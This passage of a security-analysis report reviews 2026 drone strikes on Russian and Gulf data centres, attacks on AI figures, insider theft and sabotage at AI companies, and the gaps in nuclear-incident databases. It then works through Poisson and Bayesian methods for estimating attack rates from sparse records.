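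### Ukrainian strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

On 8 October, drones hit a data centre in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, owned by Yandex, Russia's main search and AI company. The strike started a fire, and Yandex suspended operations at the site. According to Cyprus Mail, this was the first major attack on a Russian data centre in the war. Drones struck the company's largest site, in Kaluga, the next day and a third site, in Vladimir, on 11 October. In four days, Ukraine had hit three of Yandex's five large data centres.

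On 14 October, drones struck a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, is building in Balakovo. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank's data center for the first time* (2026) quotes a Sberbank executive who confirmed the attack and said that all the bank's services were running normally. Those services would not have depended on the site, which is not due for completion until 2027. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026) reports that the drone attack on Balakovo that night killed one person and damaged several residential buildings. The regional governor announced the death but did not say that it happened at the data centre.

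Like the unfinished nuclear plants at Lemoniz and Bataan, Balakovo belongs in a rate only if the exposure includes years of construction.

Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) adds a server farm belonging to VKontakte, a Russian social network, for a total of five sites in five regions. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the sites hit in October held about 11 percent of Russia's data-centre capacity. The strikes put less than that out of action, because they did not disable every site completely. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*, for example, Yandex reported that several modules of the Kaluga data centre were out of service. The Moscow Times gives an estimate of up to six months for full repairs, while Euronews gives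 one of months or years.

Reports also differ on how much data Yandex lost. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it restored 97.16 percent of customer data in its cloud and that the other 2.84 percent is gone, because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. The Moscow Times instead describes these figures as shares of the data that the strikes affected. In that case, if the strikes affected a third of all the data, Yandex lost a little under 1 percent of the total rather than 2.84 percent.

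The evidence for these strikes is better than for the ones in Ukraine because the owners confirmed them. But owners tend to play down the damage, and attackers tend to exaggerate the importance of what they hit. Yandex said after the first strike that its core consumer services were unaffected, while users reported problems with its email, file storage and payments. AWS's first estimate was also far too optimistic, though this may have been an honest mistake. A coder should therefore treat early statements from owners and attackers as provisional and go back to each case after several months.

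### Whether AI was the target

There is little public evidence that AI was the reason for the October strikes, though several headlines described them as a blow to Russia's AI ambitions, and that may have been their effect. Mint cites reports that Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centres. Mediasat notes that drones hit the warehouses of two online retailers over the summer before Yandex was attacked, which looks more like a campaign against the Russian economy as a whole. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had confirmed that the Kaluga data centre was the intended target.

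Yandex kept AI hardware at two of the sites. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* places two of the company's three supercomputers at Sasovo and the third at Vladimir, and presents them as the targets. Mint reports that all three used Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020.

But the computers may have survived. *„Яндекс“ загубила безвъзвратно 3% от облачните си данни след атаките*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that cites Reuters, reports that Yandex said the supercomputers at two of the three sites were unharmed and that it had moved them elsewhere. If the two sites were Sasovo and Vladimir, Yandex lost none of its supercomputers. No outsider has verified Yandex's account, and the company has good reason to reassure its customers and the Russian government.

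None of this was frontier AI computing by world standards. The Kaluga site has a capacity of 63 megawatts. Help Net Security cites an estimate of 751 megawatts, about 12 times as much, for the site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Sberbank, which develops a rival to Yandex's AI model, says that Russian developers are six to nine months behind American and Chinese ones. That estimate is probably generous, since Sberbank is one of those Russian developers.

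The AWS sites in the Gulf are harder to rule out. They served banks, businesses and governments, and cloud companies rarely disclose which chips are in a particular building. Customers may well have run AI models there, but no public evidence suggests that anyone was training a leading model.

So the strikes are good evidence of how a drone hit affects a large data centre and how long the owner takes to recover, but a poor basis for estimating how often anyone will attack an AI site in a country at peace. The 17 sites come from only two wars, so treating them as 17 independent events would be a serious mistake.

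### Violence and threats against people

Some attackers have targeted people instead of buildings. In April 2026, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a local data centre. The attacker reportedly left a note opposing data centres, and Bloomberg Government links the shooting to growing anger over such projects.

The same month, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who prosecutors say threatened OpenAI's headquarters after the attack. Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from someone previously associated with an anti-AI activist group.

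These cases don't fit a scheme designed for guarded sites. A house has no security perimeter comparable to a data centre's, and exposure is measured by the number of people whom the public associates with AI or with a disputed building project, rather than by the number of sites. Combining these cases with the attacks on data centres would produce a rate that was accurate for neither group.

These attacks still matter to someone assessing a site, because they show that some opponents of AI and of data centres in the United States are willing to use guns and fire. An arsonist who finds a data centre too well guarded might attack a person or a construction site instead. Two attacks in one month could be a coincidence or the start of a trend, and there are too few cases to tell.

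Concern has risen. Bloomberg Government reports that the FBI has increased its contact with data-centre owners, and that a security vendor has seen "an incredible uptick" in enquiries. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an industry association, more than half of data-centre professionals named human threats, internal or external, as the biggest security risk to their infrastructure. These are signs of concern rather than incidents, and they would probably all have increased after the strikes in the Gulf even if nothing had changed elsewhere.

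### Insiders at AI companies

The best-known sabotage of an AI company's work happened in 2024 at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ByteDance dismissed an intern in August and said in October that he had maliciously interfered with a model's training. Online posts had claimed that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those claims seriously exaggerated and said its commercial projects and large models were unaffected, but it later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

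This is sabotage by an insider under START's definitions, and the only well-known public case of someone covertly tampering with a training run. The motive is uncertain, but unconfirmed reports attribute the sabotage to a dispute over computing resources, which would fit the older cases of employees with grievances. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since the company's figure and the rumoured one differ by a factor of at least ten. ByteDance had reason to minimise the damage in public but less reason to do so when claiming compensation, so its lawsuit is more useful than its public statement.

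Theft is better documented because it has led to criminal trials. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023 he had copied confidential files about the chips and software behind Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

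The public first heard of the case when prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, nearly two years after he began stealing files, so an analyst counting insider thefts at AI companies in 2023 would have missed it. Like most of the nuclear thieves and the spies, he took what his job gave him access to. He took designs, which can help a rival build better computers, but not model weights, which would have given it a finished model.

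Other accusations have less evidence to support them. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he took confidential information about its Grok models before he was due to join OpenAI. A lawsuit is one side's account, and AI companies competing for the same few researchers have an incentive to sue. A database could include the allegation with a low veracity rating and revise the entry after a judgment or settlement.

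### Stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. None appears to have become public since.

Model weights have leaked at least twice, so "theft" needs a careful definition here. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of an older model. In both cases the developer had deliberately given the weights to outsiders, and somebody then passed them on without permission.

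If an insider is anyone with authorised access, the customer's employee was one, and whoever first leaked LLaMA probably was too. Neither needed to work for the developer, so a database that recorded only the developer's own staff would miss both. The leaks are also weak evidence of how well a company can protect weights that it never shares, and most frontier developers don't share the weights of their best models.

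A rival can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by sending it many prompts and training another model on the responses. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale through fraudulent accounts. This harms the developer, but it belongs in a separate category from weight theft because the attacker ends up with an imitation and securing the weights does not prevent it.

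Theft is much harder to notice than a fire, so a count of zero confirmed thefts is much less reassuring than a count of zero burned data centres would be. The count of thefts is accurate only if the companies noticed and disclosed every one.

### The record in one table

The table uses START's incident types where they fit. Evidence is "strong" if a court or the owner confirmed the event, "fair" if it comes from established news reports or a company's accusation against an individual, and "weak" if it comes from an attacker's claim, an untested lawsuit or an informal list. The last column shows whether the site hosted frontier AI computing at the time.

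| Date | Place | Type | Attacker | Insider | Outcome | Evidence | Frontier AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2011 | Five data centres, four in Britain and one in the US | Theft | Burglars | Unknown | Equipment stolen | Fair for two, weak for three | No |
| 2021 | Virginia, Amazon | Assault, plot only | Anti-government individual | No | Arrest, ten-year sentence | Strong | No sign of it |
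| 2022–2023 | Google, US | Theft of designs | Engineer | Yes | Conviction in 2026 | Strong | Yes |
| 2023 and 2024 | Meta and Mistral models | Leak of weights | Recipients of the weights | Probably | Weights made public | Strong for the leaks, fair for who did it | No site involved |
| 2024 | ByteDance, China | Sabotage | Intern | Yes | Training disrupted, cost disputed | Fair | Possibly |
| 2025 | xAI, US | Theft of secrets, alleged | Former engineer | Yes, if true | Lawsuit | Weak | Yes |
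| September 2025 | Nepal | Assault | Demonstrators | No | Fire | Fair | No |
| March 2026 | UAE, two AWS sites | Assault | Iran | No | One zone still inaccessible in September, some data lost | Strong | No sign of it |
| March–April 2026 | Bahrain, at least two AWS sites | Assault, perhaps unintended | Iran | No | Whole region unavailable, some data lost | Strong | No sign of it |
| April 2026 | Indianapolis, official's home | Attack on a person | Unidentified | No | Shots fired at the house | Fair | No |
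| April 2026 | San Francisco, Altman's home | Attack on a person | Man aged 20, alleged | No | No injuries, arrest | Fair | No |
| September 2026 | Ukraine, at least five data centres | Assault | Russia | No | Some sites suspended operations | Fair for the campaign, weak for each site | No sign of it |
| October 2026 | Kyiv, UkrSibbank | Assault | Russia | No | Unknown | Weak | No sign of it |
| 8 October 2026 | Sasovo, Yandex | Assault | Ukraine | No | Fire, site suspended | Strong | No, but two AI supercomputers |
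| 9 October 2026 | Kaluga, Yandex | Assault | Ukraine | No | Several modules out of service | Strong | No |
| 11 October 2026 | Vladimir, Yandex | Assault | Ukraine | No | Site damaged | Strong | No, but one AI supercomputer |
| 14 October 2026 | Balakovo, Sberbank | Assault | Ukraine | No | Damage to an unfinished building | Strong | No |
| October 2026 | Russia, VKontakte | Assault | Ukraine | No | Unknown | Fair | No sign of it |
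| November 2026 | Ukraine, MKM Telecom | Assault | Russia | No | Unknown | Weak | No sign of it |
| 2 December 2026 | Dnipro | Assault | Russia | No | Unknown | Weak | No sign of it |

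## What the records leave out

Two databases from the research centre START differ in how often they record insiders in attacks on the nuclear industry. NuFAD has 80 cases, and known insiders took part in a quarter of them. The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) has more than 200,000 attacks since 1970, according to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021). *50 Years of Terrorism against the Nuclear Industry*, by Harald De Cauwer and colleagues, found 91 attacks on the nuclear industry in the GTD up to 2020. None of the 91 entries mentions an insider.

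An analyst who saw only the second list might conclude that a guarded site faces little threat from its own staff. The lists differ mostly because they use different rules for including a case.

### Why the two databases disagree

The totals are close, but the cases are largely different. The table compares five countries, using the printed version of the NuFAD list.

| Country | NuFAD | GTD study |
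|---|---|---|
| Russia | 18 | 0 |
| United States | 16 | 7 |
| France | 8 | 14 |
| Spain | 5 | 14 |
| Japan | 1 | 9 |

(The study's American figure is uncertain. Its regional totals give ten incidents for North America, but the United States is the only North American country it lists.)

The GTD's rules on violence and motive exclude peaceful protests and thefts for money, and 14 of NuFAD's 18 Russian cases are thefts. The rules also exclude most insider cases, because up to 14 of the roughly 20 in NuFAD are thefts and most of the others are sabotage or shootings with a personal or unknown motive. De Cauwer and colleagues also dropped any incident that the GTD's coders doubted was terrorism, which would probably exclude tampering by an unidentified person.

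The rules don't explain every missing insider, though. Three of the 91 attacks took place in South Africa, and the Koeberg bombing is probably one of them. If so, its entry doesn't mention that a worker planted the bombs, perhaps because nobody updated it after this became public in 1995. In 1979, two workers at the Surry plant in Virginia damaged 62 fuel assemblies to protest against lax safety, an act that arguably meets the GTD's criteria. The GTD either omits the case or doesn't mention that the two men worked there. The absence of insiders from the entries is therefore weak evidence that none took part.

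The GTD's data for 1993 are also lost. START has recovered only summary figures, and *Introducing the 1993 Terrorism and Political Violence Dataset* (Acosta and Ramos, 2017) offers a separate dataset to fill the gap. But the loss explains almost none of the disagreement between the GTD and NuFAD. NuFAD's seven cases from 1993 are six thefts and the intrusion by the man who drove into Three Mile Island, and the GTD would probably have excluded all of them.

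The keyword search is a bigger concern. De Cauwer and colleagues searched for nine words. "Nuclear" gave 97 results, "uranium" gave ten, and the other seven, including "radioactive" and "plutonium", gave none. That is odd, because they cite an earlier study that found 12 radiation attacks in the same database. The search may not have covered all of the text. They also didn't search for "reactor" or "atomic", so they would have missed any entry that used only those words.

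Most of the 91 attacks happened away from nuclear plants. Fifteen were arson or sabotage against cables and poles, 14 were against companies in the nuclear supply chain, and 12 were against scientists or engineers. One man was responsible for seven of the attacks, all against a Japanese railway company that he thought used too much electricity. NuFAD leaves out attacks that didn't happen at nuclear sites.

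Of the 91 attacks in the GTD, 21 were on nuclear power plants, including eight on plants under construction. NuFAD lists about 13 armed attacks by outsiders on such plants, so it is missing at least eight unless the two databases divide events differently. Halverson and colleagues say that the GTD under-reports attacks on nuclear sites. That may be true overall, but NuFAD seems to omit more attacks of this kind.

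*Preliminary Analysis of Terrorist Threats Combining Radionuclides and Explosives* (Sałaciński, Wiaderek and Rzadkowska, 2024) also compares the databases and reports only 21 GTD incidents that NuFAD lacks. That figure can't be right for the 91 incidents in the GTD study, because NuFAD must lack at least 52 of them. At least 41 of NuFAD's 80 cases are thefts, peaceful breaches or plots that the GTD would exclude, so at most 39 could match. Sałaciński and colleagues presumably selected their GTD incidents differently.

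Such disagreements are common. HSToday's *The Crucial Role of Open Source Data in Combating Terrorism* compares two counts of terrorist incidents worldwide in 2022, 3,955 and 7,341, and attributes the difference mainly to definitions and collection methods.

### What the GTD's rules would do to the data-centre record

Because the Global Terrorism Database (GTD) excludes acts by states, it would count none of the roughly 17 data centres that Iran, Russia and Ukraine struck or damaged in 2026. It would also exclude the burglaries, the theft of Google's designs and the leaks of model weights, because they lacked violence or a political purpose. It would probably leave out the fire in Nepal, which it would treat as a riot, and the plot to bomb Amazon's site in Virginia, because nobody attempted the attack.

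The incidents most likely to qualify under the GTD's rules are the shooting and the petrol bomb in April 2026. Both happened at private homes, so a list of attacks on data centres under those rules might be empty, even though drones and missiles have hit many data centres.

### Secrecy and embarrassment

Some incidents are missing because the people who know about them keep quiet. Camp and Williams explain that nuclear sites may hesitate to disclose security incidents for fear of embarrassment and lost public confidence. The nuclear industry has many forums for discussing safety problems but nothing comparable for security. Camp and Williams also mention a 1979 theft of uranium oxide from a General Electric nuclear site that appears to fit NuFAD's rules but isn't in the database.

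Governments can be just as quiet about military sites. The Red Army Faction's attack on a US Army base at Giessen, West Germany, in January 1977 received little publicity, and the authorities at first denied that the base held nuclear weapons. Anyone applying NuFAD's rules that year might have left the attack out because the base supposedly held no nuclear material.

A legal duty to report makes records more complete. The NRC requires American nuclear plants to report or record security events, including internal tampering. The NRC's *Safeguards Summary Event List* (1992) draws mainly on such official channels and covers events up to 1989. It lists ten cases in which somebody found or set off a bomb or similar device, or police arrested someone with explosives. NuFAD includes only one of these, a 1977 bomb at the visitor centre of the Trojan plant in Oregon. Several of the others were too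 minor to belong in NuFAD, such as a case in which somebody shot at a gas cylinder in the woods near a plant.

Even so, the bombing counts differ widely. Sałaciński and colleagues cite an older study that counted 14 actual or attempted bombings of American nuclear facilities between 1969 and 1975. The NRC's list has four device entries for those years, and NuFAD has no American bombings. The NRC's list covers only sites it licenses, which may explain some of the difference.

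### Sabotage that looks like an accident

Staff sometimes leave a valve in the wrong position by mistake, so a saboteur who does it on purpose may never come under suspicion. According to NuFAD's entry for the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the NRC investigated 11 acts of suspected sabotage between 1980 and 1983. NuFAD has entries for only three acts that match this description: Nine Mile Point in New York and Beaver Valley, both in 1981, and Salem in New Jersey in 1982. The Salem entry mentions another suspected act a week earlier, which has no entry of its own.

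An analyst can't simply add the eight missing incidents to NuFAD's total, because some may have been accidents. If all 11 incidents were deliberate, NuFAD includes 27 percent of them. If only five were deliberate, including the three it lists, it includes 60 percent. Choosing between these figures would require knowing how each investigation ended.

The number of sabotage cases also depends on how each source defines sabotage. In NuFAD, START uses the term only for acts by insiders. In its 1992 list, the NRC's main sabotage category covers deliberate acts by anyone that could expose the public to radiation, and the NRC classes most lesser damage as tampering and vandalism. If an employee deliberately broke a non-nuclear pump, NuFAD would therefore record it as sabotage, while the NRC's list would usually record it as tampering and vandalism.

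An AI company could easily blame a deliberately corrupted training run on a software bug or a failing chip, so records of this kind of sabotage are probably at least as incomplete.

### Theft that nobody notices

NuFAD lists no theft or attempted theft from a nuclear site after 1996, only a plot. But Sałaciński and colleagues list five cases of highly enriched uranium turning up in or near Bulgaria, Georgia and Moldova between 1999 and 2011. The uranium may have come from thefts in the 1990s, and several of the finds could share one source, but the finds still suggest that at least one theft is missing from the record or was larger than the record shows.

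At any plant that processes uranium or plutonium in bulk, the amount in the accounts always differs somewhat from the amount staff can measure. Most of these inventory differences are probably measurement errors, but they can conceal a theft. At Glazov in Russia, at least 12 people stole uranium over several months, and later checks found 300 kilograms missing. An early NRC paper on alleged losses and thefts leaves out inventory differences, except those at two American plants in the 1960s, because other NRC reports cover them. Someone who read only that paper would therefore miss most of the places where an undetected theft might show up.

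Finding stolen material can reveal a theft that the owner missed. For model weights, the closest equivalent would be finding a copy on somebody else's computer or for sale online. But a state that stole weights for its own use would have little reason to let a copy leak.

### Where and when reporters are looking

Neither NuFAD nor the GTD study includes any cases from China. Chinese nuclear sites may have been unusually safe, but the press there is also much less free to report an attack, and a database built from news reports can't show which explanation is right. The same problem would affect a record of attacks on Chinese AI companies.

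Older incidents are harder to find. De Cauwer and colleagues note that the GTD probably under-reports attacks from 1970 to 1989. According to START's *History of the GTD*, its researchers also missed some attacks from after 1997 because some media sources were no longer available when they collected the data. For Europe between 1961 and 1977, Sałaciński and colleagues found three terrorist attacks on nuclear power plants in NuFAD, while the older study counted ten.

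### Plots that never become public

Police and intelligence services stop some attacks without telling the public, often to protect an informant or a method. Plots become public mainly when they lead to a trial, so a list of plots partly measures how often a country prosecutes suspects instead of deporting them or just watching them.

Compilers also miss publicly known plots. NuFAD includes plots, but Sałaciński and colleagues point out that it lacks a well-known one from 1989, when American authorities arrested members of a radical environmental group on charges that included planning attacks on several nuclear plants.

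Attackers who change their minds are even less likely to enter the record. In 1978, police arrested a man with stolen dynamite who said he had gone to the Trojan plant to bomb it but that its security had deterred him. The NRC recorded his story, which may not be true, but NuFAD omits it. The visit is known only because he was arrested and talked.

### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

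Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes show how much is missing from both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what fraction of a second catch is marked. If a quarter is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

For incidents, let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the lengths of the two lists, $m$ the number of incidents on both, and $N$ the true total. The share of the second list that also appears on the first should be about the same as the share of all incidents that appears on the first:

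$$\frac{m}{n_2} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

If NuFAD and the GTD study had 20 incidents in common, the estimate would be 80 × 91 / 20, or 364 incidents in all. With 30 in common it would fall to 243, and with 10 it would rise to 728.

These estimates would all be unreliable, because the method assumes that every incident could have appeared on either list. A theft can't appear in the GTD and an assassination away from a nuclear site can't appear in NuFAD, so the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. Restricting both lists to attacks on power plants helps. If ten attacks appeared on both NuFAD's list of about 13 and the GTD study's list of 21, the estimate would be 27, three more than the 24 separate attacks on the lists, but an overlap of five would raise the estimate to 55.

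The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. START compiled both lists mainly from news reports, so an attack that the press ignored is probably on neither. Suppose there were 100 attacks, and both lists include the 20 most prominent, plus a random tenth of the other 80 chosen separately for each list. Each list would then have 28 attacks, and about 21 would be on both. The estimate would be 28 × 28 / 21, or about 37 attacks instead of 100.

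Errors in matching records can also distort the estimate. NuFAD's printed list dates the mortar attack at Dera Ghazi Khan two years too late, so anyone matching by date would treat it as two attacks, which would reduce the overlap between lists and raise the estimate.

A list from a different kind of source, such as the NRC's official reports, would be better to compare with NuFAD. But with only one bombing on both lists, a single extra match would halve the estimate.

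### Incidents that never happened, or happened once

Databases can also overcount incidents, and NuFAD probably counts some thefts twice. It lists one theft of 4 kilograms of enriched uranium from a naval yard at Severomorsk in November 1993 and another of 4.5 kilograms from a shipyard in nearby Murmansk the same month. Both involved a naval officer, two accomplices and uranium of the same enrichment, so they are very likely the same theft.

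Two other pairs of entries may also be duplicates. NuFAD lists a theft of 3.05 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the Elektrostal plant in 1993 and one of almost 3 kilograms in 1994. It also lists a smuggling group that took uranium from an unnamed plant in the Russian region of Udmurtia in 1992, separately from the thefts at Glazov, which is in the same region. If all three pairs are duplicates, NuFAD has 13 distinct thefts from the 1990s instead of 16.

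Some entries depend on a guess about intent. NuFAD's oldest case is a 1961 reactor accident in Idaho that killed all three people present. Halverson and colleagues write that official reports classified it as a murder-suicide, which is hard to establish with no surviving witnesses. They also include computer viruses found at a German plant in 2016, though they say it is unclear whether anyone infected the plant on purpose.

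Rumours can also exaggerate a real incident. After the 2000 bombing at a research institute in Rostov-on-Don, early reports of many casualties and a release of radiation turned out to be false.

The literature can even include events that never happened. Sałaciński and colleagues criticise databases as unreliable, but they list a radioactive "dirty bomb" explosion on Oxford Street in London in 2004 that did not take place. The source was probably a hypothetical scenario. They also say NuFAD has no incidents from 1979, but the printed version has five.

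Including threats is the easiest way to inflate a count of attacks. The NRC's *Safeguards Summary Event List* (1984) has 23 entries for bomb threats and hoax devices in the second half of 1983, and nobody found a real bomb in any of these cases. Nine of the entries concern the Diablo Canyon plant in California, and one of those covers six phone calls on the same day. In 1970, a guard at the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin reported finding bomb materials, and investigators suspected that he had staged the scare.

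False entries and missing ones cancel out only by chance. If 10 percent of an 80-case list is false, 72 cases are real. If those are only 40 percent of all real incidents, the true total is 72 / 0.4, or 180. Both percentages will differ by type of incident, so analysts shouldn't apply a correction for bombings to thefts.

### A checklist for judging a database

Before using a database to estimate the threat to an AI site, an analyst can ask:

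1. Do its rules allow the loss in question? A terrorism database will have almost nothing on stolen weights, however many were stolen.
2. Who had to report the incidents, and what did they risk by reporting or staying silent?
3. Does a blank mean "no" or "nobody knows"? This matters most for insiders and motives.
4. How many known cases does it contain? Take ten incidents from court records or a regulator's files and look for them.
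5. Do its thefts account for the stolen goods that have turned up elsewhere?
6. Which countries and years have no entries, and would the press there have reported an attack?
7. Does it include failed attempts and foiled plots, and can users separate them from completed attacks?
8. Do any two entries share a month, a region and a quantity?
9. Can users see the source and the quality of evidence for each case?
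10. When did someone last correct it? START asks users to report errors and missing cases, but that only helps if somebody updates the entries.

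## Estimating a rate from few incidents

Insider sabotage at nuclear power reactors is a good worked example because NuFAD provides a count of incidents and the nuclear industry keeps good records of how long each reactor has run. The same calculation works for any guarded site.

### Counting the events

By START's definitions, the printed NuFAD list from Halverson and colleagues has 12 acts of sabotage. Four of them don't belong in a count for operating power reactors. The 1961 accident in Idaho happened at an army reactor, Koeberg was not yet running when Wilkinson bombed it, and the other two were shootings, at a Russian missile site and at the Madras plant in India. That leaves eight:

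- Surry, Virginia, 1979
- Nine Mile Point, New York, 1981
- Beaver Valley, Pennsylvania, 1981
- Salem, New Jersey, 1982
- Palo Verde, Arizona, 1985
- Ignalina, Lithuania, 1992
- Blayais, France, 1995
- Doel, Belgium, 2014

Only the Surry and Ignalina entries have a named culprit. For the other six, an insider is the most likely explanation, but nobody has proved it. Palo Verde is also doubtful because its first reactor was still starting up when the tampering took place in June 1985. The suspected tampering at San Onofre in 2012 would probably qualify, but NuFAD omits it.

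### Dividing by the exposure

The exposure comes from the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2015), a yearly set of statistics from the International Atomic Energy Agency. By the end of 2014, when the web version of NuFAD stops, the world's power reactors had run for a total of 16,097 reactor-years. The IAEA counts each reactor from the day it joins the grid and leaves out long shutdowns. The rate is

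$$\frac{8}{16{,}097} \approx 0.0005 \text{ per reactor-year}$$

or 5 per 10,000 reactor-years, which is one act of sabotage for every 2,000 years that a reactor runs.

The IAEA's *International Status and Prospects for Nuclear Power 2025* (2025) gives a newer total of about 20,200 reactor-years up to the end of 2024. Dividing the same eight events by that figure would lower the rate by a fifth, but only because the event count ends ten years before the reactor-year total.

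### The Poisson model

Eight is partly a matter of luck. With the same underlying danger, the world might have had five acts of sabotage, or 11. The *Poisson model* shows how much luck to expect, provided that events happen independently of each other and at a constant rate. Let $\lambda$ be the rate and $T$ the exposure, so that the expected number of events is $\mu = \lambda T$. The probability of seeing exactly $k$ events is then

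$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718 and $k!$ means $k \times (k-1) \times \dots \times 1$. If the expected number is eight, the chance of getting exactly eight is only 14 percent, while the chance of getting between four and 12 is 89 percent. An analyst who happened to live in a world with five events would report a rate of 3 per 10,000, and one in a world with 11 would report 7, although the danger in both worlds was the same.

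### The exact interval

The analyst doesn't know the true expected number of events and has to estimate it from the eight observed. The usual method is to find the range of expected numbers compatible with that count. If the expected number were 3.45, eight or more events would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 15.76, eight or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, so values outside that range are hard to believe. Dividing both limits by 16,097 reactor-years gives a 95 percent interval of 2.1 to 9.8 events per 10,000 reactor-years.

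A spreadsheet can find the limits for any count $n$ from the chi-square distribution, where the first subscript is the percentile and the second is the number of degrees of freedom:

$$\text{lower} = \tfrac{1}{2}\chi^2_{0.025,\;2n} \qquad \text{upper} = \tfrac{1}{2}\chi^2_{0.975,\;2n+2}$$

Statisticians call this interval exact because it uses the Poisson probabilities themselves. A common shortcut is the count plus or minus twice its square root. This works well for a count of 80, but for a count of two it gives a lower limit below zero.

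The interval allows for chance but not for mistakes or disagreements about which cases to include. The next table repeats the calculation under four definitions.

| Cases included | Events | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named culprit only | 2 | 1.2 | 0.2–4.5 |
| All but Palo Verde | 7 | 4.3 | 1.7–9.0 |
| All eight | 8 | 5.0 | 2.1–9.8 |
| All eight, San Onofre and the Madras shooting | 10 | 6.2 | 3.0–11.4 |

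Leaving out Palo Verde makes little difference to the rate. Counting only incidents with a named culprit cuts it by three-quarters. The strictest and loosest definitions give rates that differ by a factor of five, about as much as the two ends of the interval for eight events. A more sophisticated formula can't remove that difference, so the analyst has to decide whether to estimate the rate of proven or probable sabotage.

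### When the count is zero

For many of the worst outcomes, the count is zero. Dividing zero by the exposure gives a rate of zero, which nobody should believe. But a long quiet period does rule out high rates. Under the Poisson model, the chance of no events is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for the rate gives

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

This is the *rule of three*. If nothing has happened in $T$ years of exposure, the analyst can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below $3/T$. (The exact two-sided interval has a slightly higher upper limit, 3.7 divided by $T$, because it reserves half of the 5 percent for the lower end.)

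According to *50 Years of Terrorism against the Nuclear Industry*, none of the 91 attacks on nuclear targets in the GTD breached a reactor's containment or released radiation. Reactors ran for about 15,600 reactor-years between 1970 and 2014, so the upper bound for such a release is 3 / 15,600, or 1.9 per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the 438 reactors operating at the end of 2014 would have one release about every 12 years. The true rate is probably far lower, but the record is too short to show this, and the reasons for thinking so come from engineering and from what attackers seem to want.

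The bound is much weaker for a new kind of site. The invented example used earlier for frontier AI sites had 40 site-years without a serious attack, which gives an upper bound of 0.075 attacks per site-year, or one attack on each site about every 13 years.

The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed any event. If owners detect only a quarter of thefts, a record with no thefts gives an upper bound of $12/T$ instead of $3/T$.

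### Starting from a prior

The methods so far use only the incident count. A Bayesian analyst starts with a *prior*, a range of rates judged plausible before seeing the data, and then updates it. For Poisson counts, the most convenient prior is a *gamma distribution* with two settings, $a$ and $b$. They work as if the analyst had already seen $a$ events in $b$ years of exposure. After $n$ new events in $T$ new years, the average of the updated distribution is

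$$\frac{a + n}{b + T}$$

Suppose an analyst expected about one act of sabotage per 1,000 reactor-years but was very unsure. Setting $a = 1$ and $b = 1{,}000$ expresses this. After the eight events, the estimate is 9 / 17,097, or 5.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95 percent interval of 2.4 to 9.2. The prior has little effect because it counts as one event, compared with the eight observed. With data from a single reactor that had run for 40 years without sabotage, the same analyst would get 1 / 1,040, or 9.6 per 10,000, an estimate that comes almost entirely from the prior.

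The method also makes it easy to add new data. Reactors ran for about 4,100 reactor-years between 2015 and 2024. If somebody searched those years as thoroughly as the NuFAD researchers searched the earlier ones and found no sabotage, the old record could serve as the prior, and the new estimate would be 8 / 20,200, or 4.0 per 10,000. The same division was wrong earlier because it included those years without such a search.

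A decade without incidents would be weak evidence that sabotage had become rarer. The old rate would produce an average of about two events in ten years, with a 13 percent chance of none.

The choice of prior matters most when there is no other record to use. Two common settings are meant to express ignorance, $a = 1$ and $a = 0.5$, both with $b = 0$. The chance of at least one event in the next $t$ years of exposure is

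$$1 - \left(\frac{b + T}{b + T + t}\right)^{a + n}$$

After 40 site-years without an attack, the first setting gives a 50 percent chance of at least one attack in the next 40, and the second gives 29 percent. The data are identical, so the whole difference comes from the choice of prior, even though both priors are meant to express ignorance. Anyone who reports a Bayesian estimate from a count this small should therefore say which prior they used and show the result with another one.

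### From one reactor to a fleet

A rate of 5 per 10,000 seems negligible to the manager of one reactor. It looks different to a regulator or an insurer responsible for a hundred. For $N$ reactors over $t$ years, the chance of at least one event is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda N t}$$

One hundred reactors over ten years make 1,000 reactor-years, so the expected number of events is 0.5 and the chance of at least one is 39 percent. At the two ends of the interval, that chance is 19 and 62 percent.

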